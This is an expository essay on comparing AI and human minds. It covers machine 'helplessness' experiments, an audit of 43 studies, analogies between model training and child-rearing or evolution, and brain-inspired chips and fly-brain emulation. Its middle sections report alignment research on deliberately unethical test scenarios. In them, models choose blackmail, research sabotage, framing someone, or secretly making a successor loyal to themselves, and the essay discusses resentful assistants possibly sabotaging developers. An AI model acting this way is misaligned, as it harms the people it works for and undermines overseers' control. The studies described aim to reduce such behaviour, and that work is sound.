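Results that the forecasts miss are more interesting. When Schulz and Scheuber reran the experiment on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score repeatedly fell further after the relaxation texts than any forecast had predicted. They consider this a good place to start looking inside the network, not evidence of anxiety. In the original study, the neutral text, a vacuum cleaner manual, had also unexpectedly lowered the score, but it didn't in the new runs.

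Forecasts don't work for states that training has put in the weights, because there is no text to show the forecasting model. Here Schulz and Scheuber propose a "told copy". This is the model as it was before the training, with the training examples or a description of that training in its context. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, then reading about the experience had the same effect as having it, and the result again can't exclude extrapolation. If it doesn't, training did something that the description could not. (Researchers must first check that the copy can use such a description at all, since a small model might just ignore it.)

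An experiment on people shows why the difference between being told and learning from experience is worth testing. Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps made people afraid of a face in three ways. Some received a shock after seeing it, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups sweated slightly when they saw the face. When it was shown too quickly to see consciously, those who had felt or watched the shock still responded, but those who had only been told about it did not.

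If language models can forecast how patients will respond to therapy, researchers could use them to choose which treatments to trial first, then check the forecasts against the results. Wekenborg asks why a model with so much human knowledge shouldn't be able to predict how someone with depression reacts to a treatment. It may well be able to, but this supports using the model as a forecaster, which doesn't require the model to be sad. Wekenborg also suggests tailoring the forecast to a patient's age and gender, which may be difficult. When Binz and colleagues gave models such details about the participants in psychological experiments, the models' predictions hardly improved.

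### How one experiment divided two theories

The third criterion is the hardest, as the history of learned helplessness shows. In 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier reported that dogs given shocks they couldn't control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. Their passivity looked like depression, and for decades the usual explanation was that the dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference.

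The opposite explanation fits the same behaviour. Prolonged shock may make any animal passive by default, and an animal that can stop the shocks may learn to suppress that passivity. On this theory, the animal that escapes has learned something, rather than the helpless one. Both theories predict that animals without control will give up and animals with control won't, so repeating the experiment on more animals could never show which is correct.

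José Amat and colleagues tested the two theories against each other in 2005. They let rats stop the shocks by turning a wheel, but silenced the ventral medial prefrontal cortex, which the second theory says control acts through to suppress passivity. If helplessness were learned, these rats should have been fine afterwards, because they had been in control. If passivity were the default, they should have become passive. The rats learned to turn the wheel, but in a new escape task a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control. After this and later work on the same circuit, Maier and Seligman accepted that passivity is the default, the reverse of their original theory.

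Besides producing a machine that gives up, a study of machine "helplessness" should therefore name the theories, find an intervention for which they predict different results, and check that forecasting models can't predict the result from the input. The safest intervention is to change the network and leave its text unchanged, as in the proposed devaluation experiment for compulsive habits.

The rule is strict and could reject a machine that works as a theory describes. If textbooks report a theory's predictions, forecasting models can usually reproduce them, so a match in behaviour doesn't count as evidence. Schulz and Scheuber accept this because they think a false match would do more harm than a missed one, but they haven't measured how often their rule rejects a true match.

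### Forty-three studies

The 43 studies that Schulz and Scheuber audited did best on the criterion about cause. Eleven fully met it. Another 25 partly met it, usually because they had a proper comparison but recorded only a score. No study of a machine trained on text had ruled out extrapolation with a test. In 13 studies, the researchers' own data supported an explanation other than a shared process.

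The experiments that led researchers to ask whether chatbots can develop a gambling addiction have one such problem. The chatbots could set their own bets on a losing slot machine, which is closer to an animal experiment than a questionnaire is. But in half of the prompts, the researchers told them that the machine might have hidden patterns, and the signs of an illusion of control were most prominent with those prompts. A chatbot isn't deluded if it looks for a pattern after being told there might be one.

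All three studies that compared competing theories were inconclusive. In the study of disordered speech in psychosis, the results matched neither theory. A study of depression compared the number of symptoms that each theory's simulation produced, instead of first identifying where the theories' predictions should differ.

The third was Schulz's own preprint on learned helplessness, so the authors were assessing their own work along with everyone else's. They had one language model, Claude Opus 5.5, code every study and another, GPT-6 Astra, code them all again without seeing the first ratings. The two models agreed on the overall class of 41 studies but agreed less often on which alternative explanations the studies had excluded, and no human coder has checked either model's ratings. The broad finding seems reliable, because a reader can easily confirm that a study never ran a forecast or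 a told copy. However, both tests are new, so it is not surprising that nobody had used them.

The extrapolation problem couldn't arise in nine of the studies, either because the machines had never learned from text or because every condition used the same input. Sofroniew and colleagues' steering experiments with Claude avoid it for the second reason, since amplifying the "desperate" pattern changed the model's behaviour without changing the prompt. The pattern could still belong to a character learned from text, and the experiments weren't designed to test a theory of desperation in people.

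The preprint is the closest anyone has come to repeating Seligman and Maier's experiment on a language model. Schulz trained pairs of identical copies of a small model. Both copies took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. Nothing in the text described helplessness. The copy with control later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, which would happen by chance about once in 65,000 tries if control made no difference. Schulz didn't run a told copy, so extrapolation remains possible. The rewards might also have strengthened a confident character that the model had learned from its training text. Repeating the procedure on a network never trained on language would test this second possibility, because the network would have no such character to strengthen.

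## Is training a model like raising a child?

People compared training a machine to raising a child before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one to simulate an adult's. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He thought the mechanism would be simple enough to program, and guessed that the education would take about as much work as a human child's.

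Turing didn't think that reward and punishment would be enough, because they give the pupil very little information. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing the words, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. So the teacher also needs something like language. *Computing machinery and intelligence* adds that the teacher will often know very little about what is going on inside the pupil, which is still true of the people who train language models.

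A language model resembles the notebook in that the program defining its network is short, and nearly everything the model can do comes from weights that begin as random numbers. Whether the rest of the comparison holds depends on what training puts into those weights.

### Developers as parents

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the character it wants its Claude models to have. In it, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, and try to explain the rules they keep. They worry that a model may learn more from a rule than the behavior it requires. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person.

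On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law, Askell describes how the document is used in training (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). The model generates conversations where the document is relevant, then reads the whole document and works out how Claude should respond. The results can serve as training examples. In reinforcement learning, a model compares several responses and judges which best fits the document, and that judgment becomes the reward. Most of the day-to-day "parenting" is therefore done by a model applying a text that people wrote.

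The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests in *How to Raise Your Artificial Intelligence* that caregiving could be a powerful metaphor for people's relationship with AI, because every generation has to help new and different minds acquire the right goals. She adds that nobody is close to raising AIs as if they were human. Askell and Carlsmith also see some likeness to parenting but call their task "quite different", because Anthropic has far more influence over Claude than a parent has over a child and has a commercial interest in the result. They seem right about influence, since family upbringing made little difference in the twin studies, while a developer can drastically change a model's behaviour in an afternoon.

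### The detached lever

The classic objection to raising an AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. His *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) retells a scene from an old science-fiction show in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. Their captain removes a lever from its bridge and takes it back to his own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery it controlled.

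Yudkowsky thinks kind parenting is like a lever that works only because it is connected to machinery in the child's brain. People notice the parenting because it varies from child to child, and overlook the machinery because every child has it.

Yudkowsky also argues from biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also detect the cold and grow fur in response. Someone who sees only the cold and the fur may conclude that the cold alone produced the fur. Likewise, he argues, a child who returns kindness for kindness must have inborn machinery that detects kindness and produces that response. A fish or a lizard given a human upbringing would not turn out like a human child.

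A child's brain doesn't simply copy what it is exposed to. Children who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages turn it into a creole, a full language with a grammar that the mixture lacked. Many abused children grow up to be decent adults. According to Yudkowsky, Soviet schooling failed to produce selfless workers because no known childhood produces selfless people.

An AI would have none of this machinery unless its programmers put it there. Without it, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would keep that goal however lovingly it was raised. Yudkowsky thinks programmers would be foolish to try to add the machinery, because a program that becomes nice if its parents are kind but firm is harder to write than one that is always nice. Programmers who don't know how to write the easier program won't know how to write the harder one.

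### What pre-training puts behind the lever

In 2008, when no language model could hold a conversation, Yudkowsky was arguing against people who hoped to raise a machine whose code they had hardly specified. Pre-training has since changed the argument, because it gives a network a great deal of machinery that no programmer wrote, including a grasp of how people usually respond to kindness, cruelty, praise and unfair treatment. Further training can act on that machinery.

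Pretraining is an odd substitute for inborn responses, though. A child is born with one set, while a network learns how all sorts of people respond, including saints, bullies and fictional robots. Marks and colleagues point out that many fictional AIs, such as the Terminator, are bad role models. A network that has learned it is writing an AI's lines might draw on these characters, a risk that children don't face in growing up. Early in post-training, assistants sometimes express a wish to take over the world to make paperclips, which presumably comes from stories about that danger.

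Pre-training also supplies responses that Yudkowsky thought no programmer would ever write line by line, such as those of a sullen teenager who resents its makers. Marks and colleagues worry that if the Assistant is a character who believes that people have mistreated it, the network may also portray it as resentful, and perhaps as willing to sabotage its developer. For this reason, they recommend treating the Assistant well, whether or not it can suffer.

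So Yudkowsky's claim about which behaviour is easier to produce seems to be backwards for language models. Human text is full of niceness that depends on how others behave, and a network learns it without extra effort from developers. They have to work hard to produce niceness that persists regardless of treatment, because it is rare in the text. But his central point still stands that the same treatment can have different effects on different machinery, so researchers have to run experiments on models to learn how a kind upbringing affects them.

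The word "upbringing" also covers both how people treat a model and what it is trained on. A user who is kind to a chatbot changes only the context, and the effect ends with the conversation. A developer who wants to change the weights usually trains the model on text in which somebody behaves well, which is closer to giving a child books than to being kind to the child.

### Role models in the training text

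In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training text about AI affects a model's behavior. They compared four language models whose training text covered AI differently. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they removed most of the text about AI. For two others, they added invented documents, such as news articles and science fiction, until these made up about 1% of the text. The AIs in one set of documents behaved badly when facing a difficult choice, and those in the other set behaved well.

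The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to its own. The invented documents covered similar situations to some of the scenarios but not to others. These are the shares of bad choices before post-training:

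| What the model read about AI | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Web text and badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text and well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, including in scenarios that the documents didn't cover. The evidence that the bad examples had an effect is much weaker. In the scenarios where they seemed to matter, the first and third models both scored close to the 50% expected from choosing between two actions at random. In the other scenarios, the bad examples made no difference. Removing text about AI helped, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI does some harm, but adding good examples helped far more.

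The difference survived post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one with ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs throughout pre-training ended up behaving better than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train bad behaviour out of a model that has learned to represent it clearly. When they added the bad examples only late in pre-training, some of the harm lasted. Marks and colleagues cite the study as showing that malign descriptions lead to a more malign assistant, but only some versions of the experiment showed this.

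The good examples may have worked partly because they contained arguments as well as good behaviour. Many of the documents describe an AI that considers the harmful action and explains why it won't take it. The training also slightly lowered average scores on general tests of ability, by 2 to 4 percentage points. Starting with good examples did not protect the model against emergent misalignment.

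These are small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers had the budget for only one training run per condition. An experiment on Claude comes closer to how an assistant behaves when given a task.

### Teaching the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to stop Claude from blackmailing people in tests. The tests give a model a goal and a tempting but unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of trials on average.

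The researchers first tried showing the model good behaviour. They trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and didn't give in, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. They then produced new examples by telling the assistant to think carefully about ethics and honesty, and removed that instruction before training. In these examples the assistant again did the right thing, but it also tended to discuss why. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text.

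A much smaller set of examples, about 3 million tokens, worked just as well. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The resulting model also did better on a broader test of behaviour than the models trained on temptations, which matters because a developer can't anticipate every temptation.

The researchers conclude that reasons matter more than actions, but one of their own checks complicates this. Claude had drafted each piece of advice and then revised it to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped the revision, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training at all. The unrevised advice presumably contained reasons too, so it seems to matter a lot which reasons the assistant gives and how well it gives them.

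In a parallel finding from 1967, Martin Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein reported that children whose mothers explained how their behaviour affected others tended to show more advanced moral development than children whose mothers relied on threats and force. This is only a correlation, and parents may explain more to children who already listen. The experiment on Claude is better evidence about Claude than the study of mothers is about children, because the researchers controlled what the model read.

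But explanations may not work on a model the way they do on a child, who can come to see that an argument is right. According to the persona selection model, training makes the Assistant more like the kind of person who would have written the response. An assistant that refuses to blackmail someone but gives no reason could be principled, timid or just inattentive, while one that explains the refusal well is more likely to be principled. The researchers also found that bad behaviour fell further when the model was told during training to stop at nothing and then shown an admirable response. This fits the same account, because someone who behaves well despite such an instruction must be fairly firm about it. A direct test would be to train one model on good arguments in a callous voice and another on poor arguments in a caring voice.

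Kutasov and colleagues also tried role models and explanation together. They trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, then on ordinary conversations. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though the documents didn't target blackmail. In some of the stories, the AI showed good "mental health", for instance by setting boundaries and handling criticism calmly. Adding about 12,000 of these stories reduced bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the examples of mental health caused the improvement or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

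These benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour. A harder test would be later training that rewarded bad behaviour, the equivalent of a well-raised child spending years in bad company. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

In Future Perfect's interview *Claude has an 80-page “soul document”* (2026), Askell was asked whether such training shapes Claude's character or only the character it pretends to have. She replied that she wants "more and better science" on the question. In one relevant finding, models trained on the constitution answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think?". The models had learned what Claude was supposed to believe without fully answering as Claude. Children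 can also recite their parents' values without sharing them, but they don't usually have to learn that they are the person being described.

### Evolution or a lifetime?

People disagree about how far to trust such training partly because they disagree about which human process it resembles. One side compares it with evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more descendants, and for most of human history, people who wanted sex had more children. People still want sex, but many now use contraception. In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that AI would probably follow the same pattern. As a system became much more capable, he expected its abilities to carry over to new circumstances, but not the good behaviour its developers had trained into it.

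Turing had already likened his method to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection, though he hoped it would be faster.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who proposed shard theory, compare training with what one person learns in a lifetime. Natural selection shaped people's values only indirectly, by changing genes. Genes build a brain with certain inborn rewards and ways of learning, and the brain then acquires its values from experience. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, while a brain has about 100 trillion connections, so the genes can't specify most of what a person learns. Training, by contrast, adjusts the weights that produce a model's behaviour.

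In 2023, Pope also denied that contraception is an example of one trained system meeting new conditions. No prehistoric person learned to want children and then encountered contraception, and today's adults acquired their values while growing up with it. Pope would describe ancient and modern people as two separate training runs on different data, so it isn't surprising that they turned out differently.

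This is right about individual people, but it doesn't completely refute the example. Natural selection shaped inborn rewards that once led fairly reliably to children but no longer do under new conditions. A developer who designs a reward and lets a machine keep learning from it in a changing world would face a similar problem. Most developers of language models currently train the weights and then fix them, so Pope's objection is strong in their case.

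The comparison with a lifetime has its own weakness, the detached lever. Pope and Turner observe that billions of people have grown up to care about things, and that this is a lot of evidence about how values form. But all of those people had human brains with human inborn rewards. By Turner's own account, learning through reward doesn't generally produce a learner that wants the reward. Both comparisons therefore allow a gap between what training selects for and what the system comes to pursue, though they differ on how large and predictable that gap is.

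Language models now provide more direct evidence. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its training in harmless behaviour consisted of conversations. The model then behaved badly in tests where it could use software tools. This is a case of one trained system meeting new conditions, and its good behaviour only partly carried over, as the comparison with evolution would suggest. Yet training on a few million tokens of well-reasoned advice, also in the form of conversations, carried over to those tests very well. A developer could not have predicted from either comparison that one set of conversations would work and the other wouldn't.

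Marks and colleagues recommend thinking about assistants in human terms, but they call the training of language models "quite unlike biological evolution or human learning". If they are right, no argument should rest on either comparison alone. Either comparison can still suggest what might go wrong, but it takes an experiment to find out whether it does.

### How much, in what order, and when

Model training and child development are easiest to compare in language learning, where researchers have data on both. Turing's guess about how much education a machine would need was far too low. A child hears between 2 and 7 million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. The small models that Tice and colleagues trained read about 550 billion tokens, or roughly 400 billion words, which is over 4,000 times as much. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36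 trillion tokens.

Children's ability to see and touch things can't explain most of the difference, because children who are born blind learn to speak fluently. Turing thought the case of Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear, showed that education needs communication in both directions more than it needs any particular sense. A network in pre-training has no such exchange. It can't ask what a word means, and nobody adjusts the next sentence to help it understand.

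Some of the gap comes from how developers train models. In the BabyLM Challenge of 2023, researchers competed to train the best model on at most 100 million words. The winners did better on the organisers' tests than some models trained on trillions, partly by going over the same text many times, which children don't do. Many teams also tried a human-style curriculum that moved from simple to harder text, but it mostly didn't help.

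Children and language models learn language in only partly similar orders. In 2022, Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen compared when children and several language models learned roughly 600 common words. How often a word occurred mattered much more for the models than for the children. Children also learn words for concrete things early, presumably because they can see and handle them, but the models showed no similar tendency. In 2023, Linnea Evanson and colleagues found a closer match in grammar. They trained 48 copies of GPT-2, which learned grammatical skills in a consistent order, and some of the stages matched those of 54 young children. All of these models are old and small by current standards, but the amount of language they were trained on is closer to what a child encounters.

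Some human learning depends heavily on timing. Vision has a critical period, a stage at which the brain needs normal input to develop properly, so a baby with untreated cataracts may never see well, even if surgeons remove them later. In work first released in 2017, Alessandro Achille and colleagues found a similar effect in image-recognition networks. When they blurred the pictures at the start of training and waited too long to sharpen them, the network never caught up. Turning the pictures upside down at the start did no lasting damage, so the effect depended on losing fine detail.

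Language seems to work differently. People generally find a second language harder to learn after childhood, and adults who stop using their first language usually keep most of it. In 2024, Ionut Constantinescu and colleagues trained language models on one language and then another. Starting late didn't make the second language harder to learn, and the models forgot the first when they stopped receiving it. The models showed a critical period only when the researchers made their weights harder to change partway through training. This is some evidence that the human critical period comes from how the brain matures, because learning alone didn't produce one.

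Good role models don't seem to need to come early either. When Tice and colleagues added their documents about well-behaved AIs only in the last 1% of pre-training, the finished assistant made bad choices 15.2% of the time. With ten times as many documents spread throughout pre-training, the figure was 13.2%. So a developer who discovers a fault late doesn't have to restart training from scratch. But a network that can still learn good behaviour at the end of its training can also lose it, so developers have to repeat their tests after every later round of training.

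## What does building a machine on the brain's principles involve, and does it work?

A language model's network resembles a brain only loosely, and some engineers want to build machines that copy the brain much more closely. If psychological comparisons hold for any machine, they should hold for one like that. But people use "brain-inspired" for at least four kinds of work, which copy very different things.

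| Kind of work | What it copies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Neuromorphic hardware | Neurons that communicate by brief pulses, with memory next to the circuits that use it | How the brain learns, and what it learns |
| Learning methods inspired by neuroscience | One idea at a time, such as strengthening rewarded actions | Nearly everything else about the brain |
| Brain-like AGI | The brain's main algorithms for learning, planning and motivation | Any individual's memories, and possibly human drives |
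| Brain emulation | The wiring and activity of a particular brain | Whatever is finer than the chosen level of detail |

Brain-like hardware and brain-like software are largely independent. A neuromorphic chip, which imitates neurons, can run a chatbot, and a brain-like AGI could run on ordinary chips. The two can also be combined. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) simulates a fruit fly's brain on a neuromorphic chip.

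Steven Byrnes, who gives inborn drives a large role in human values, developed most of the detail behind the idea of brain-like AGI. In his *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented for machines. The cortex learns a model of the world, the brain plans with that model, and the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the rewards. Programmers who copied this system could choose any rewards, so the machine might think like a person without wanting anything people want.

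Emulation tries to copy a particular brain. *the state of brain emulation report 2025 launched* defines it as a computational model meant to match a brain's biological components and internal chains of cause and effect. To build one, researchers have to record the brain's activity, map its wiring and turn both into a working simulation.

### Why copy the brain?

The brain is the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts, and it shows that a machine with general intelligence must be physically possible. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, less than many laptops. It also learns from little data. A child becomes fluent from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs.

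Each of these supports a different project. The brain's low power use is a reason to study its hardware, but a more efficient chip wouldn't reduce the amount of text a model needs for training. To do that, engineers would need to copy how the brain learns.

The argument from power is also weaker than it looks. A machine that matched a person's abilities but used 1,000 times as much power as the brain would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, well below most people's wages in rich countries. Efficiency matters a great deal for phones, small robots and companies that run millions of copies of a model, but high power use isn't what prevents anyone from building a machine with human abilities.

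### How a spiking neuron works

Most neuromorphic chips use some version of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It keeps a running total, called the membrane potential, which incoming pulses raise and which leaks away between pulses. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out a pulse of its own (a "spike") and starts again from zero. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, write this in steps:

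new v = λ × (1 − s) × v + x

Here v is the potential, λ is the share of it that survives each step, and x is the new input. The term s is 1 if the neuron has just fired and 0 otherwise, so firing wipes out the old potential. Suppose that λ is 0.8, the threshold is 1, and each incoming pulse adds 0.5:

| Step | Input | Potential | Does it fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | No |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.90 | No |
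| 3 | 0 | 0.72 | No |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.08 | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | No |

If the same three pulses arrived five steps apart, the potential would peak at about 0.72 and the neuron would not fire. The neuron therefore responds to pulses that arrive close together.

An ordinary chip running a neural network fetches each weight from memory, multiplies it by an input and adds the result to a total. It usually does this even when the input is zero. Neurons on a neuromorphic chip send pulses that are either present or absent, so the chip can add the weight without multiplying. When no pulse arrives, it can skip both the fetch and the addition. The saving depends on most neurons being quiet most of the time, because each pulse requires more additions.

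Pan and colleagues estimate the energy this could save in a language model. On older chips, multiplying and adding 16-bit numbers uses about 1.5 picojoules, doing the same with 8-bit numbers uses 0.23, and an 8-bit addition alone uses 0.03. Their model averaged 1.13 pulses per input. At one addition per pulse, that comes to 0.034 picojoules, which is 97.7% less than the 16-bit figure and 85.2% less than the 8-bit multiply-and-add figure.

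That is a calculation from idealised assumptions, and it covers only the arithmetic. Moving data often uses more energy than calculating with it, and the chip could skip fetching weights only for the 18.4% of inputs that produced no pulses. In a follow-up, *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) designed a circuit for the same kind of arithmetic and simulated it in detail. It drew 46% to 48% less power than a comparable 8-bit circuit and took up 71% less area. The power saving is still good, but it is well below 85%, and nobody has yet manufactured the circuit.

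### What the chips can do

One of the largest neuromorphic systems, Intel's Hala Point, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons on 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, according to the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). It went to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, each far more complicated than the artificial neuron in the table. The number of neurons is a poor guide to what a system can do.

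The same review describes IBM's NorthPole, which on image recognition achieved up to five times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip. NorthPole isn't strictly a spiking chip. Its efficiency comes largely from keeping memory next to the circuits that calculate, so this layout may be more useful to copy from the brain than the pulses.

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most informative comparison for language models. The researchers adapted a small model with 370 million weights to Loihi 2 and compared it with models of similar size on a Jetson Orin Nano, a low-power Nvidia computer for devices such as robots. The comparison covered texts of different lengths.

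| Model and hardware | Energy per generated token (millijoules) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted model on Loihi 2 (estimated) | 405 | 41.5 |
| Llama-style model on the Jetson | 719 to about 1,200 | 12.8 to 15.2 |
| Qwen model on the Jetson | 785 to about 1,200 | 12.6 to 15.4 |
| Adapted model on an H100 | 9,800 to 10,100 | 13.2 to 13.5 |

Loihi 2 used about half the energy of the Jetson and was nearly three times as fast. The H100 looks very inefficient here, but only because it was writing one reply at a time, and data-centre chips are efficient when they serve many users at once. When reading a 16,000-token text, which a chip can process in parallel, the H100 used 0.9 millijoules per token and Loihi 2 used 3.7.

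The adapted model also performed worse, averaging 39.6% on six multiple-choice tests where guessing would give about 33%, while the Qwen model averaged 51.1%. Abreu and colleagues attribute this gap to training, which is plausible because a conventional model from the same earlier study as the adapted model scored only 41.1%. The adapted model's weights can take only three values, whereas the Jetson models used 16-bit numbers, so part of the saving may come from cruder arithmetic rather than from anything brain-like. The Loihi figures are also estimates from an unfinished implementation. The advantage is probably real for small devices that handle one user at a time, but we can't tell from this comparison how large it would be for a model that people would want to use.

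### Language models with spikes

Larger spiking language models exist, but their makers did not train them from scratch. Pan, Feng and colleagues converted an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B, by replacing its attention mechanism (the part that relates each token to earlier ones) with versions that need less computation and encoding its internal signals as pulses. They then trained it on another 150 billion tokens, under 2% of what such a model usually needs. That was enough because the converted model inherited most of its weights from one that had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens, not because it learned like a brain.

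Models lose some ability when converted. The 7-billion-weight SpikingBrain scored 65.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 74.2% for the model it was converted from. A 76-billion-weight version came within two points of that same model. SpikingBrain2.0 did better for its size, averaging 66.3 on eight tests against 69.6 for the similar-sized Qwen3-4B. The gap was much wider on hard mathematics, where its best version solved 46.7% of the problems from a 2024 competition and Qwen's reasoning model solved 76.7%.

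The researchers ran the main tests on versions that used ordinary numbers, so most of these losses came before they added any pulses. Switching to pulses lowered the 7-billion-weight model's average score by only about one more point. The main gain came from attention that needs less computation, not from pulses. Given 4 million tokens of text, SpikingBrain2.0 began answering ten times sooner than Qwen3-4B while running on ordinary Nvidia chips.

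The neurons are also less brain-like than their name suggests. The leak and the fixed threshold made large models hard to train, so Pan, Feng and colleagues removed the leak and let the threshold vary. On ordinary chips, the pulses are replaced by whole numbers that count how often a neuron would have fired. The result is close to a way of rounding numbers so that a suitable chip could process them efficiently.

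For psychological purposes, a converted model is the same kind of thing as the original. It learned from the same text, and whatever character it has comes from that text. The fact that it transmits numbers as pulses is no reason to expect it to form habits or revise beliefs in a more human way.

### A fly in a computer

Emulation has progressed furthest with the fruit fly, because researchers have mapped the connections of its whole brain and nerve cord. This map, called a connectome, records which neurons connect and at how many points, but not how strong each connection is or how each neuron behaves. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that the simplest simulations give every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection by counting contact points.

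Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a simulation of this kind from 172,433 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They did not train it, and they took all the neurons' properties from an earlier model. They first stimulated 15 pathways whose function biologists already know. Seven behaved as they do in a real fly. For example, sugar-sensing neurons activated the neuron that extends the mouthparts, and bitter-sensing neurons suppressed this response.

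In the simulation, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump fired when it should have, but its signal never reached the muscle. An electrical connection helps carry that signal in a living fly, and the map records only chemical connections. When the researchers added that connection by hand, the pathway worked.

They then put the network in a simulated body and let 20 virtual flies search nine arenas for sources of odour:

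| Version of the fly | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Each neuron keeps its number of connections, but with shuffled partners | 18% |
| A random walk at the fly's speed | 7% |
| The fly's own leg commands replayed from a different angle, with no sensory feedback | 2% |

The shuffled control shows that the particular wiring matters, not just the number of connections, but the wiring contributed less to the result than the first row suggests. A hand-written rule compared the odour on the fly's left and right and turned the fly accordingly. The network mainly supplied a single number for how attractive the odour was. In a separate arena, flies without the brain region that produces this number found no odour sources, but they found every source when the researchers fixed the number at about its normal value.

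The researchers also had to correct how the simulated flies learned. After an odour was paired with a punishment signal, all 20 flies avoided the odour. They also avoided it when the punishment had come without an odour, so they hadn't learned a connection between the two. About two-thirds of the cells that should respond selectively to odours fired almost regardless of what the fly smelled, compared with 5% to 10% in a real fly. Once the researchers reduced one class of connections to 15% of its original strength, the flies learned to avoid the odour only when it had accompanied the punishment.

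Training a simulated animal to behave realistically is a much weaker test. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes a deliberately absurd example in which researchers connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The result walked like a real fly, even though worms have no legs. Mineault makes a similar point about viral videos of fly brains playing computer games. One video's creator admitted that the system had learned a single track and barely used what the fly "saw".

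A simulation is more convincing when its internal activity matches the animal's. At a conference in November 2026, researchers presented a digital fly with each of its 96 leg muscles connected to the neurons that control it. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports that when the digital fly turned left or right, the neurons that carry commands down from its brain showed patterns like those in living flies. Activating these neurons also made it turn.

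Mapping larger brains is expensive. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million for imaging and another $7 to $21 billion for people to check the tracing. Computing power looks like a smaller obstacle. Researchers have simulated a mouse cortex with 9 million neurons, and *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator for 100 trillion connections, about as many as a human brain has. But nobody has a wiring map of a human brain to run on such a simulator. The Allen Institute's *how far are we from a human brain simulation* calls human brain emulation "likely a few decades away".

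### Does AI need the brain's algorithms?

Builders of brain-like AGI wouldn't have to map a brain, but they would have to know what algorithms the brain uses. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody knows in full detail how the brain plans and learns from reward. Researchers disagree even about the outline. Byrnes thinks the cortex learns from scratch, while evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think evolution equipped it with specialised abilities.

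The Wright brothers studied soaring birds and copied some of what they saw, but they left out the flapping and added a propeller. Copying nature helped once they knew which parts mattered. That is a weaker conclusion than sceptics of copying the brain usually draw from the fact that aircraft don't flap their wings. Nobody can say yet which parts of the brain matter for intelligence.

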